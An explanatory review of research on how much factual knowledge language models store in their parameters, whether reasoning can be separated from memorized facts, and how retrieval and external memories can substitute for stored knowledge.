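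Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for any one token. For these models, the total number of parameters predicted the scores better than the number used per token. Allen-Zhu and Li's results are consistent with this. Their mixtures of 32 experts used less than a tenth of their parameters for each token, but stored only about a quarter less knowledge than ordinary models of the same total size.

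The first version of Li's paper, published in April 2026, estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters, and the figure spread widely on Twitter. Sturb and LawrenceC reran the analysis in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026) and found two serious problems. One was that 131 of the questions, over 9%, were ambiguous or had the wrong answer. For example, there are several capes called Cape Simpson, but Li accepted only the one in Greenland.

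The other problem was in the scoring. Li subtracted a point for each wrong answer, so a small model that guessed a lot could end up with a negative score on a tier. According to the paper, these scores stayed negative, but the code raised them to zero. That made small models look closer to large ones than they were, so each extra point at the top seemed to require many more parameters. After correcting both problems, Sturb and LawrenceC got about 1.5 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. They thought this showed how much the answer depends on choices that nobody has a good way to make, and didn't offer it as a better estimate.

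Li replied that an AI agent had generated the paper and code in about four days, that he had known the paper was premature when he released it, and that the method can't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. When he tried other reasonable combinations of settings, the estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. His revised version drops 89 flawed questions and the penalty for wrong answers. It estimates GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

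That range is wide because a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in size. If 16 points correspond to a tenfold difference, an error of five points doubles or halves the estimate, and a company can easily move a score by five points by choosing different training text or making its model more cautious. Only a couple of open models have a trillion parameters or more, so there is also little data for fitting the top of the line. The method can show that one model knows more obscure facts than another, but it's a poor way to estimate a particular model's parameter count.

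### Have models become better at storing facts?

The scores are more useful for checking whether newer models store more facts in the same number of parameters. On many tests of skill, newer models clearly do more with fewer parameters. An earlier analysis found that the size needed for a given level of capability halves about every three and a half months, a trend known as the densing law. If the storage of facts followed the same law, scores on Li's questions should rise by 1.3 points a month among models of equal size.

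Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, factual knowledge scores adjusted for model size rose by only 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose by about two points a month after the same adjustment. Scores on SimpleQA, OpenAI's collection of short factual questions, hardly changed, though only ten of the models had published scores.

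Sturb and LawrenceC tried to overturn this result by adjusting for each model's developer, leaving out the models that defined the tiers, and changing the scoring rules, but it held each time. They objected only to Li's claim to have falsified the densing law, which was never meant to cover facts.

Storage may still have improved somewhat. The top of Li's margin of error is 0.33 points a month, or about four points a year. At the slope he measured, that gain is equivalent to increasing a model's size by nearly 80–85% each year. The data rule out the tenfold yearly improvement that the densing law implies, but not a slower one. Even so, better methods have improved the storage of facts much less than they have improved reasoning. This is evidence that capacity is a real limit, since researchers have had strong reasons to get around it.

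### Do models run out of room in practice?

Even small open models answer most of Li's first-tier questions, which cover common facts. Long-tail facts, which appear rarely in the training text, are harder to store. There are a great many of them, and each is useful to very few people. Lu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data to memorise everything in Wikidata, a public database of facts.

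Kandpal and colleagues showed in 2023 that models answered questions better when more documents in their training text contained the relevant facts. On rare facts, accuracy rose with the logarithm of model size, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the number of parameters by the same factor. Li found the same pattern in much newer models. A tenfold increase in size added 30 points on the fourth tier of questions, where the larger open models had partly learned the answers. It added only eight points on the sixth tier and two on the seventh, where those models had only begun to learn them.

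A model can also miss a fact because its training text doesn't state it often enough, so lack of room isn't the whole reason. Even a famous subject can have facts that are rarely stated. People often mention a famous bridge, for example, without saying when it opened. Among well-known places and institutions in Li's sample, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47% of the time. They did better than expected on the founding years of academic journals and worse on those of towns, probably because a town's founding date tends to appear only in the history section of its Wikipedia page.

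The same was true of computer scientists. Citation counts explained only about a third of the variation in whether models recognised them. Creating something with a distinctive name that spread through tutorials and blog posts helped far more. Every model recognised Tri Dao, who developed the widely used method FlashAttention and had about 3,000 citations in Li's data, while some researchers with more than 10,000 citations were unknown to most models.

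Capacity and repetition are hard to separate, because a model with more capacity needs less repetition to learn a fact. Song and Ye's models memorised data much faster when it took up a smaller share of their capacity. If that holds for large language models, a bigger model can learn a fact from a handful of mentions when a smaller one would need hundreds. Developers could also repeat rare facts more often. Allen-Zhu and Li had a language model rewrite each biography 40 times, and the extra versions took up almost no more capacity. But repeating facts takes more computation, and developers would have to choose which of the many rare facts to repeat.

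### Wrong answers and refusals

In a closed-book test, where a model can't look anything up, it can answer a question correctly, answer it wrongly or decline to answer. SimpleQA counts these three outcomes separately. An accuracy score alone doesn't distinguish wrong answers from refusals, although a wrong answer can do harm and a refusal usually doesn't.

In Li's revised results, which cover models up to June 2026, GPT-5.5 answered 82.6% of the questions correctly, averaged over the tiers, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 80.5%. The best open models scored in the low to mid 70s. On the hardest tier, even the leading models got only 22–28%, some of it by lucky guessing. (Li left Google's newest models out of the ranking because one of them had helped to define the tiers.)

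When models failed on the three hardest tiers, they failed in very different ways:

| Models | Share of failures that were wrong answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 98–99% |
| Google's small Gemma models | 89–97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35% |
| Claude models, on average | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% |
| The mini and nano versions of GPT-5 | 3–4% |

GPT-4.1 almost never responded "I don't know" when it lacked the answer, while the small GPT-5 models nearly always did. A high score for knowledge doesn't guarantee this caution. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, a news article on the model's release, reports that GPT-5.5 had difficulty distinguishing questions it could answer from those it couldn't.

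A model can also score below what it knows because it declines to answer. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points below its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it declined 85% of the fifth-tier questions, compared with 15% for the older model. Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 61.9%, which Li also attributes to frequent refusals. Nobody outside the company can tell how many of the declined questions these models would have answered correctly.

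Letting a model reason before it answers can show whether it has stored a fact that it otherwise fails to recall. Li tested 30 models with and without reasoning, and reasoning raised scores by 2.3 points on average. The gains were largest on moderately obscure questions and disappeared on the most obscure ones. So models fail on some moderately obscure facts because they can't recall them, as Calderon and colleagues found, but the rarest facts are probably not in the weights at all.

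More parameters would help with those. But at Li's slope, doubling a model's size adds only about five points, and the company pays for the larger model every time someone uses it. One reader of Sturb and LawrenceC's post doubted that training models on the rarest knowledge would remain worthwhile, and was surprised that developers hadn't already stopped.

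## Can a model lose its facts and keep its reasoning?

Karpathy would remove most rare facts from language models, partly to save money but also because he thinks those facts make models worse at reasoning.

In a July 2024 post quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Karpathy wrote that models are so large because developers ask them "to memorize the internet". He argued that ordinary text mixes examples of good thinking with facts, so a model that learns the thinking also learns the facts. He expected models to get larger before they could get smaller, because developers would need large models to rewrite the training text. He thought a model as small as GPT-2, trained on a perfect text, would be strong by the standards of 2024, though it might not remember every fact about chemistry.

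In a 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy said that pretraining gives a model both knowledge and general methods for solving problems. He called the methods a cognitive core and wanted to keep them while removing much of the knowledge. He thought models rely too much on what they have memorized, so they do badly when a task differs from what is common online. People, he said, are poor at memorizing text, which forces them to look for general patterns.

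Karpathy guessed that a good core might need only a billion parameters. It would detect when it lacked a fact and look it up. Patel thought it might need far fewer, because OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with 20 billion parameters, was much better than the original GPT-4, which he estimated had more than a trillion. Karpathy replied that a model still needs some basic knowledge, because it couldn't reason internally if it had to look everything up.

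Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* (2025), predicted that the cognitive core hypothesis is wrong. He agreed that unneeded facts use computation and that a model with just enough knowledge would suit many tasks, but he didn't believe that knowledge hinders reasoning. He imagined a version of himself who was just as clever but knew far less, and thought that person would be "effectively kind of dumb", as young people can be. He also doubted that forgetting explains why children learn well, since they spend a great deal of time learning and their genes may prepare them for things like language. He thought a billion parameters wouldn't be enough for a good conversation about anything.

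A core that small would know far less than current models, but perhaps as much as a person. If Landauer was right about how much an adult remembers, the core could store that much in half its parameters and use the rest for methods. Mowshowitz's objection is therefore stronger against a core that knows very little than against one that is merely small.

A narrower version of Karpathy's claim is only about training. Memorizing a passage quickly improves a model's predictions, which leaves the model less to gain from finding a general explanation. Facts would then do their harm early in training, and a model that had already learned good methods could hold any number of facts. Song and Ye's small networks behaved like this when they had a lot of spare capacity. If this version is right, removing facts from a finished model can't give it a method it never learned.

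### Removing memorized text from a trained model

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the AI research company Goodfire tried to remove what a trained model had memorized. Their main language model was OLMo-2 7B, which has 7 billion parameters and whose training text is public. They collected memorized passages for which the model, given 64 tokens, produced the next 48 exactly.

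Their method uses curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when someone changes the weights. Near the bottom of a valley in the loss, a small change of size $d$ in one direction raises it by about

$$\Delta L\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,c\,d^2$$

where $c$ is the curvature in that direction. For a single memorized passage, some directions are very sharply curved, because exact recitation needs precise weights. But different passages depend on different directions. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1,000 for one passage in 10,000 and zero for all the others. Its average curvature is only 0.1. A direction with a curvature of 5 for every passage has an average of 5. Across a large sample of text, then, the directions that support recitation look flat, while those that many passages share look curved.

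Nobody can calculate the full curvature of a model with billions of weights, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. It divides a table of weights into components, each of which responds to one pattern in the incoming signals and affects one pattern in the outgoing signals. A component's estimated curvature is how strongly its incoming pattern tends to occur multiplied by how much the loss depends on its outgoing pattern. To edit the model, they kept the components with the highest estimated curvature, enough to make up 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero in three of the model's 32 layers.

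The method doesn't need a list of passages to remove, although Merullo and colleagues used some passages they knew the model had memorized to decide which layers to edit. The results below are the percentage of answers that were correct, or of passages the model recited exactly.

| Task | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorized training text | 99.9 | 3.4 | 3% |
| Reciting famous quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 16% |
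| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 40% |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 66% |
| Trivia from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 83% |
| Trivia with a relevant Wikipedia page in the input | 76.0 | 72.0 | 95% |
| Working out whether a logical expression is true | 76.4 | 81.2 | 106% |

After "Double, double toil and trouble", the original model continued with the next line of *Macbeth*, while the edited one kept repeating "toil and trouble". The edited model still named Paris as the capital of France. Common facts, such as the largest city in a country, mostly survived, but accuracy on the names of company heads fell by 78%. Many passages mention a country's largest city, so the weights that store it probably look less flat than those that store a rarely mentioned fact.

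The trivia results are the best evidence for Karpathy's view. The edited model lost about a sixth of its accuracy when it had to answer from memory, but only about a twentieth when it could read a relevant page. It could still find answers in a text when they were no longer in its weights.

The evidence on logic is weaker than the table suggests. An improvement of 4.8 points on 250 questions is only 12 more correct answers, which could be luck. On some other logic tasks, the original model was hardly better than guessing. It scored 34.8% on a task about three people swapping objects, where guessing gives 33%, so the edit had almost no ability to remove. The edited model was also worse at predicting ordinary text. Its loss was about 0.18 higher, which is roughly four times as much as GPT-3's loss would fall with twice as much training text.

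Merullo and colleagues also tested whether memorization does harm. They trained image models on photographs, 10% of which had random labels that the models could learn only by memorizing them. After the edit, a model's accuracy on new photographs rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, and it gave the right label for two-thirds of the mislabelled training photographs. So it had learned general methods that memorization was partly hiding. But most of the memorized labels were false, and a model trained only on correct labels reached 77.2%, so the experiment doesn't show that memorizing true facts does similar harm.

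### Why arithmetic is the awkward case

The edit hurt the model's performance on arithmetic more than on trivia. If it had separated facts from reasoning, arithmetic should have survived, because a short rule can replace any number of stored sums. In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original and edited models both worked out that they had to add 20, 80 and 160, but the original got 260 and the edited one got 220.

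One explanation is that the model had memorized many small sums, which Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a shorter account of the work, compares to children learning a multiplication table. Another is that the model had a proper method for adding, but the weights for it looked as flat as those for a rare quotation because most text contains no sums. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show which explanation is correct.

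Under either explanation, the edit separates widely used weights from rarely used ones rather than reasoning from facts, so it keeps some common facts and removes some rare methods. A calculator would make up for the lost arithmetic, but other specialised methods may be just as vulnerable. Goodfire asks whether developers could apply the edit and then train a few useful skills back in. That might work, but they would need to know which skills had been lost.

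### Which documents teach a model to reason

Researchers can also examine whether facts and reasoning are separate by looking at where a model learned them. Ruis and colleagues estimated how much the probability of an answer would change if a document had counted for more or less in training. They found that mathematical answers depended more on documents that demonstrate a method than on ones that contain the answer.

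Documents that give the formula for the slope of a line between two points, or implement it in code, were among the 100 most influential for all 20 slope questions with the larger model and for 16 of the 20 with the smaller one. Individual documents also tended to influence mathematical answers less than factual ones, and total influence varied less across the mathematical questions. That would make sense if a model can learn a method from any of many documents but can learn an obscure fact from only a few. Pages from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, appeared among the most influential documents for mathematics about ten times as often as chance would predict.

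Ruis and colleagues' finding that arithmetic relied on general procedures seems to contradict the sheep problem, where Merullo and colleagues found that it relied on narrowly used weights. The results may differ because Ruis and colleagues measured influence on a whole written solution, including the steps that set up the calculation. The edited model in the sheep problem could still write those steps and failed only at producing the final number.

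The same study also makes it harder to believe in a single core. The documents that influenced slope problems generally didn't influence other kinds of problems, such as arithmetic. The models seem to have learned a separate procedure for each type of problem, with little sign of a general method for all of them. Lenat and Feigenbaum would have counted those procedures as knowledge, so a core that kept every useful procedure might need quite a lot of knowledge, even if it contained few facts. However, the study covered only three simple kinds of mathematics, and it left out the part of the network that moves information between words, where more general methods might be.

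### Larger models or more text?

If storing facts takes parameters and learning methods takes training text, the best size for a model should depend on what its developer wants it to do. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters. Training takes roughly $6ND$ operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens, so a fixed compute budget can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. The smallest budget in the study, $6\times10^{18}$ operations, can train a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, or one with 500 million parameters on 2 billion tokens.

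Roberts and colleagues found that, at the same compute budget, larger models did better on questions about facts, while smaller models trained on more text did better on computer code. The training mix could have explained this, since 58% of it was factual text and only 20% was code. So they changed the proportions and trained new models at the smallest budget. As they included more code, the best model for code became larger. But when they compared a mix containing a given share of factual text with one containing the same share of code, the best model for facts still had more parameters, and the gap widened as that share rose. They think this is because facts are harder to compress.

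The researchers used code to represent reasoning because reasoning is hard to define. Code is an imperfect substitute, since programmers also have to remember the names of thousands of functions. When the researchers looked only at Python, a very common language, the difference between code and facts was larger, perhaps because small models had trouble learning the details of rarer languages.

This supports the idea that a model built for reasoning can be smaller than one built for knowledge. It doesn't show that extra parameters or facts harm reasoning. When the budget is fixed, a larger model gets less training, and that alone could explain why it does worse at code.

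### GPT-4.5 and the small reasoning models

Two models that OpenAI released in early 2025 provide something close to a natural experiment. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* describes two ways to make models more capable, more pretraining and more training in step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4.5, released that February, was the result of more pretraining. According to *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, it was the company's biggest model at the time and had no training in step-by-step reasoning. A month earlier, OpenAI had released o3-mini, a small model with a lot of that training.

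The table shows OpenAI's own results on SimpleQA's factual questions, GPQA's science questions and AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students.

| Model | SimpleQA | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 62.5% | 36.7% | 71.4% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 9.3% | 53.6% |
| o3-mini | 15.0% | 87.3% | 79.7% |

The small model correctly answered fewer than a quarter as many factual questions as GPT-4.5, but more than twice as many mathematical ones. Their scores were much closer on science, which needs both facts and reasoning. Data Phoenix's *OpenAI releases the long-awaited GPT-4.5 Orion, its last non-chain-of-thought model* reports GPT-4.5's result on SimpleQA, the factual test, and Helicone's *GPT 4.5 Released* reports all the results on the mathematics and science tests.

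A model can clearly excel at competition mathematics without much knowledge of obscure facts. But o3-mini probably did better than GPT-4.5 because it was trained differently and spent longer on each problem. GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o both answered without long reasoning, and GPT-4.5 had much more knowledge and got four times as many mathematics problems right. If memorized text were seriously holding models back, GPT-4.5 would probably have done worse than GPT-4o, although the two may have differed in other ways as well.

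A fairer comparison became possible in April 2025, when OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini. *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reported that o4-mini did better on AIME than any other model OpenAI had tested. In the *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, o4-mini scored only 20% on SimpleQA, compared with 49% for o3. So the smaller model recalled far fewer obscure facts than o3 but was no worse at this kind of mathematics.

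OpenAI then moved its spending in the same direction. Each earlier GPT model was about a hundred times larger than the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* (September 2025) estimated that GPT-5 broke this pattern because OpenAI concentrated on the stages after pretraining, including training in reasoning.

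OpenAI was deciding where the next dollar would help most, which doesn't mean it considered knowledge unimportant. Epoch AI counted only the final training run. It thought OpenAI had probably used more computation on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5, including experiments, and it expected training runs to grow again. Li's results also give no sign that leading models have been getting rid of facts, since GPT-5.5 is a very capable reasoner and still came top.

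### A billion parameters in 2026

Small open models have improved quickly. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best ones that run on an ordinary gaming graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less on several tests. Some of those tests include factual questions, but mostly on established subjects, where a small model can store many of the facts it needs.

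In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a billion parameters, the size Karpathy suggested, for about $1,500. HRM-Text has a fast module and a slow one, and it runs each several times before producing a token, so it does about four times as much calculation as an ordinary model with the same number of parameters. They trained it only on instructions paired with responses, without ordinary web text, and counted only its errors on the responses.

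They compared it with other small models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and on two sets of mathematics problems. GSM8K has word problems for schoolchildren, and MATH has harder problems from competitions.

| Model | Training tokens (trillions) | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM-Text 1B | 0.06 | 60.7 | 84.5 | 56.2 |
| Ouro 1.4B | 7 | 67.4 | 78.9 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 36 | 64.5 | 53.0 | 34.2 |
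| Llama 3.2 3B | 9 | 58.0 | 77.7 | 48.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 | 59.6 | 38.4 | 24.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 6 | 65.8 | 75.5 | 40.0 |

HRM-Text had the best mathematics scores in the comparison, but three other models beat it on MMLU. Knowledge and mathematics scores also vary separately among the other models. Llama and Gemma are almost equal on MMLU, yet Llama solved twice as many mathematics problems. Ouro had the highest MMLU score but did worst on MATH.

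HRM-Text's training text explains much of this. It included large collections of worked mathematics problems similar to those in this kind of test. Wang and colleagues searched the training text for test questions and found signs that the overlap had helped on only one benchmark, a reading test. However, they searched for matching runs of words, which would miss reworded questions. Larger models had also written many of the training examples, as Karpathy had predicted, so HRM-Text's total cost is higher than $1,500 if the cost of those models is included.

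The researchers also trained an ordinary transformer with a billion parameters on the same material, using a similar amount of computation. It scored 48.4 on GSM8K with ordinary training, and 75.1 when they counted only errors on the responses and let the model read each instruction as a whole. Replacing the transformer with their own design added another 9.5 points. The change in training also raised the MMLU score from 40.6 to 53.2, and the new design raised it to 60.7. The new design therefore improved the use of knowledge as well as reasoning, so the results don't separate the two as neatly as the mathematics scores suggest.

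MMLU is also a lenient test of knowledge because it gives four options for each question. Guessing scores 25%, and a model may recognise an answer it couldn't have recalled. None of the eight benchmarks Wang and colleagues used asks for obscure facts without giving options. HRM-Text shows that a model trained on little general text can be good at school mathematics, but it doesn't show how little knowledge such a model needs to be useful.

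### Medicine and law

Most of these experiments measure reasoning with mathematics, where it is easiest to separate from factual knowledge. A competition problem includes nearly all the relevant facts, and the theorems needed to solve it fit in a few textbooks. Doctors and lawyers depend on far more facts, and their knowledge is much harder to separate from their reasoning.

Merullo and colleagues tested their edited model on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam that usually gives ten options, so guessing scores about 10%. In health, the score fell from 34.5% to 30.1%. The model kept about 82% of its advantage over guessing, which is nearly the same as the share of its accuracy it kept on trivia answered from memory. In mathematics it kept only 44% of that advantage, presumably because the edit damaged its arithmetic. The law score fell from 18.8% to 17.5%, but the original score was so low that the drop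 shows almost nothing. Psychology also requires many facts, but its score rose by a point. Medicine may depend on the removed weights more than logic does, but results from one modest model on one exam aren't enough to establish this.

In *Knowledge or Reasoning?*, Juncheng Wu and colleagues (2025) divided models' written solutions to medical and mathematical questions into steps. They scored each solution on whether the facts in its steps were correct, and separately on how much each step reduced the model's uncertainty about the right answer. A step that raises the probability of the right answer from a quarter to a half, for example, contributes one bit. A solution can therefore contain correct facts that bring the model no closer to the answer, or make steady progress until a false fact leads to an error.

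The researchers tested versions of Qwen, a family of open models, including some that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. That general training in reasoning didn't carry over well to medicine. Training on medical examples raised accuracy because it supplied knowledge the models needed, even though their individual reasoning steps became less informative. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, also helped by teaching the models to leave false or irrelevant facts out of their reasoning.

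The last result gives Karpathy some support, because the models did better when they used fewer facts. But they improved by choosing among the facts they had, which required knowledge of which ones mattered. For example, ACE inhibitors, a common kind of blood-pressure drug, can cause a dry cough. A doctor who doesn't know this has little reason to ask a patient who has had a dry cough for weeks about their prescriptions, however well the doctor reasons, and a model without this fact may never look it up.

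## Can documents outside a model replace knowledge inside it?

Any list of side effects for ACE inhibitors mentions the dry cough, so a model that can search doesn't need to have memorized it. Karpathy's small core relies on this kind of lookup. A disk holding all of Wikipedia also costs far less than the processors for a model large enough to have memorized it. But the model still has to search for the right thing, and the search program has to find it.

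### How a model looks something up

The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, which Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2020. With the English Wikipedia as the library, it works like this:

1. A program splits the articles into passages. At 100 words each, Wikipedia's 4.5 billion words make about 45 million passages.
2. A neural network called an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of perhaps 1,000 numbers. Its developers have trained it to give similar vectors to a question and a passage that answers it.
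3. When someone asks a question, the same network turns the question into a vector, and the program looks for the passages with the most similar vectors.
4. The program puts the best few passages into the language model's context, next to the question.
5. The language model writes an answer, using both the passages and its own weights.

To compare two vectors, the program multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. Suppose each vector had only two numbers and the question's were (0.8, 0.6). A passage at (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while one at (1, 0) would score 0.8, so the first would rank higher. The program can search millions of passages quickly because it has computed their vectors in advance. The drawback is that no network reads the question and a passage together until the search is over.

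Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, compare an external store to a shopping list, which replaces the hard task of recalling what to buy with the easier one of recognising it, without improving the shopper's memory. Calderon and colleagues found that models had encoded many facts they couldn't recall, so an external document may help even when the fact is already in the weights.

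One search often isn't enough to answer a question. Suppose someone asks whether the director of *It Happened One Night* lived to see the Moon landing. The question's vector will probably match passages about the film and about Apollo 11. But the year Frank Capra died may be in a passage that mentions neither, and the search may miss it because the question doesn't name him.

A search agent, a language model that can run searches at any point, avoids this problem. It searches for the film and finds that Capra directed it, then searches for Capra's death and finds that he died in 1991, 22 years after the landing. If a search returns nothing useful, the agent can reword it and try again. It can look up who directed the film, but it still needs the knowledge that the question depends on when the director died.

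Putting more passages into the context doesn't fully replace good searching. Liang and colleagues point out that long inputs take a lot of computation to process, that irrelevant passages can interfere with the answer, and that models tend not to use material in the middle.

### Why a library can grow without a bigger model

A model's weights have limited room, while a library can always take another book. Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, turned this into two theorems. The first is a counting argument, based on the $2^{bP}$ settings that $P$ parameters of $b$ bits each allow. If a model has to be able to memorize any possible database, it needs at least one setting for each. For $N$ people, with $V_a$ possible values for each attribute $a$, this means

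$$bP\;\geq\;N\sum_a\log_2 V_a$$

Houliston and colleagues invented people with four attributes, choosing from 7 birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations. Storing these attributes takes 2.8, 14.0, 7.7 and 6.6 bits respectively, or about 31.2 bits per person. If each parameter stores two bits, a model needs at least 15.6 million parameters to store a million people, and about 125 billion to store eight billion.

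The second theorem is about a model that can query a database. To answer a question, the model has to recognise which attribute is being asked about, write a query in the right format, copy the person's name into the query, and copy the result into its answer. Houliston and colleagues proved that a transformer with at most eight blocks can do this for any number of people. Its parameter count grows at most with the square of the number of attributes. A model that can look up occupations for a million people therefore needs no extra parameters to do it for eight billion.

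They tested this on tiny transformers with 2,000 to 600,000 parameters. Models that had to memorize needed about eight more parameters for each extra fact. Since a fact in this experiment averages 7.8 bits, these models stored roughly one bit per parameter, half of what Allen-Zhu and Li measured. Models with a database stopped needing more parameters at around 1,000 facts. With fewer facts, they memorized the answers instead of looking them up, and did very badly on a new database. With more facts, they learned to write queries that worked on databases they had never seen.

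The first theorem assumes that the values are unrelated, but real facts are often related. When Houliston and colleagues made members of a family likely to share a birthplace, address and occupation, smaller models could memorize the same number of facts. The number of parameters needed still grows with the number of independent facts.

The second theorem has more restrictive assumptions. The database has to contain the right answer, and every question has to follow a known template that includes the exact name to look up. A patient who asks why they have been coughing for weeks hasn't named a drug, and "possible causes" isn't a field with one short value. The theorem also shows only that a suitable transformer exists, although the experiments suggest that ordinary training can find one. The facts still take up space, although storing them in a database costs less than storing them in the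 model.

Li divides a model's parameters into those that store facts, those that carry out procedures such as reasoning, and those that handle language. A database like this one can replace only the first group. Nobody knows how large that group is in a leading model, so the theorems don't show how small a model with a perfect database could be.

In a 2026 talk with the same title as the paper, Odonnat quoted Montaigne's preference for a well-made head over a well-filled one. His evidence that memorization does harm comes from a further experiment, in which the researchers taught up to 50,000 invented facts to six existing models with up to 8 billion parameters. Memorizing the facts made the models worse at choosing plausible endings for short descriptions, and the smallest models declined most. Learning to query took fewer than 20 training steps and left this ability almost unchanged.

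That is good evidence against trying to add thousands of facts to a finished model. It's weaker evidence for Karpathy's view that facts learned in pretraining get in the way, because intensive training on one narrow kind of text can damage a model whatever the text contains. Houliston and colleagues also note that, once training is over, a model can answer from memorized facts without writing a query and waiting for the result.

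### What a bigger library improves

In 2021 Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind built RETRO, a model that retrieved passages from a store of text during training and afterwards. The store contained almost 2 trillion tokens, split into 64-token pieces. With 7.5 billion parameters, RETRO predicted a varied collection of text about as well as GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Some of the gain from retrieval came from test passages that also appeared in the store, but an improvement remained when the researchers looked only at text with little overlap.

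RETRO did well on factual questions after further training. On a collection of mathematics problems, it did no better than an ordinary model of similar size, and Borgeaud and colleagues suspected that the passages it retrieved for those problems weren't useful.

In 2024 Rulin Shao and colleagues built MassiveDS, a public store of 1.4 trillion tokens, and let models search larger and larger parts of it. Scores on factual questions kept rising with no clear sign of levelling off. On these questions, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with the store did better than the 13-billion-parameter version without it. The gains were smaller on MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects, and only the weaker models improved on medical exam questions. Up to this point, outside documents seemed to substitute well for stored facts but poorly for reasoning.

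In 2025, Xinxi Lyu and colleagues thought earlier document stores had been either too narrow or too hard to search accurately. They removed most of the low-quality web pages and combined the rest with textbooks, academic papers and mathematical writing. With a single search per question, their store raised scores by 10% on MMLU, 14% on the difficult science questions of GPQA and 19% on MATH. These are relative gains, so a model that solved 40% of the MATH problems alone would solve about 48% with the store.

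A library may help with mathematics because it can contain worked examples. Such documents mattered most for mathematical answers in Ruis and colleagues' study of pretraining. Reading one just before answering may also help the model. The library would then supply procedural knowledge, which Houliston and colleagues' database of birthdays couldn't do.

Documents outside a model should help most with facts that the model is unlikely to have stored. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) confirmed that recall of scholarly references improves with model size and with the amount of training text on the topic. These two factors explained about 60% of the variation in recall across 16 models, and where recall was weakest, the models made up plausible references. This fits a 2023 finding by Alex Mallen and colleagues that retrieval helped models with little-known people and places but sometimes misled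 them about famous ones.

Adding documents can also make a model worse overall. *Mixture-of-Memories* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on five sets of mostly factual questions, giving them the five Wikipedia passages that best matched each question. Mistral 7B's average score rose slightly, from 32.1 to 33.4, but Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 33.2 to 30.3. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, Llama's score fell by almost seven points. The test used small models and one simple search method, so a better system might have avoided the loss. Still, a model that can answer a question correctly on its own can get it wrong after reading five passages that don't contain the answer.

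### Memories trained to work with a model

A document is written for people, so the model has to read it again each time it uses it. Several recent designs keep knowledge in a separate memory but train the model and memory to work together. These designs differ in what the memory holds and how the model retrieves it.

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, moved facts into a database before a language model could memorize them. They trained a smaller model on GPT-4o's annotations of 1,000 documents, then used it to mark the facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. This produced a database of 54.6 million entries such as (Napoleon, birth date, August 15, 1769). They then inserted a lookup into the training text wherever one of these facts appeared. They trained the language model to write the correct lookup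 for Napoleon's birth date but not to predict the date itself, so it was less likely to memorize the date.

This 382-million-parameter model wrote factual text about as accurately as LLaMA 2 7B, which is 18 times larger. The comparison favours the smaller model because its database came from the same encyclopedia that the test uses to check facts. It also predicted Wikipedia articles better than ordinary models of the same size trained on the same text, but did only as well as them on five tests of language understanding. If storing facts had been crowding out other abilities, those scores might have improved too. However, models this small do poorly on such tests, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

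DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did find a benefit with Engram, a design that stores a large table of vectors for sequences of two or three tokens. The model calculates an entry's address directly from the tokens, so it doesn't have to search. For example, "Milky Way" always leads to the same place in the table. The network then adjusts how much of the vector it uses, since the same words can also mean a chocolate bar.

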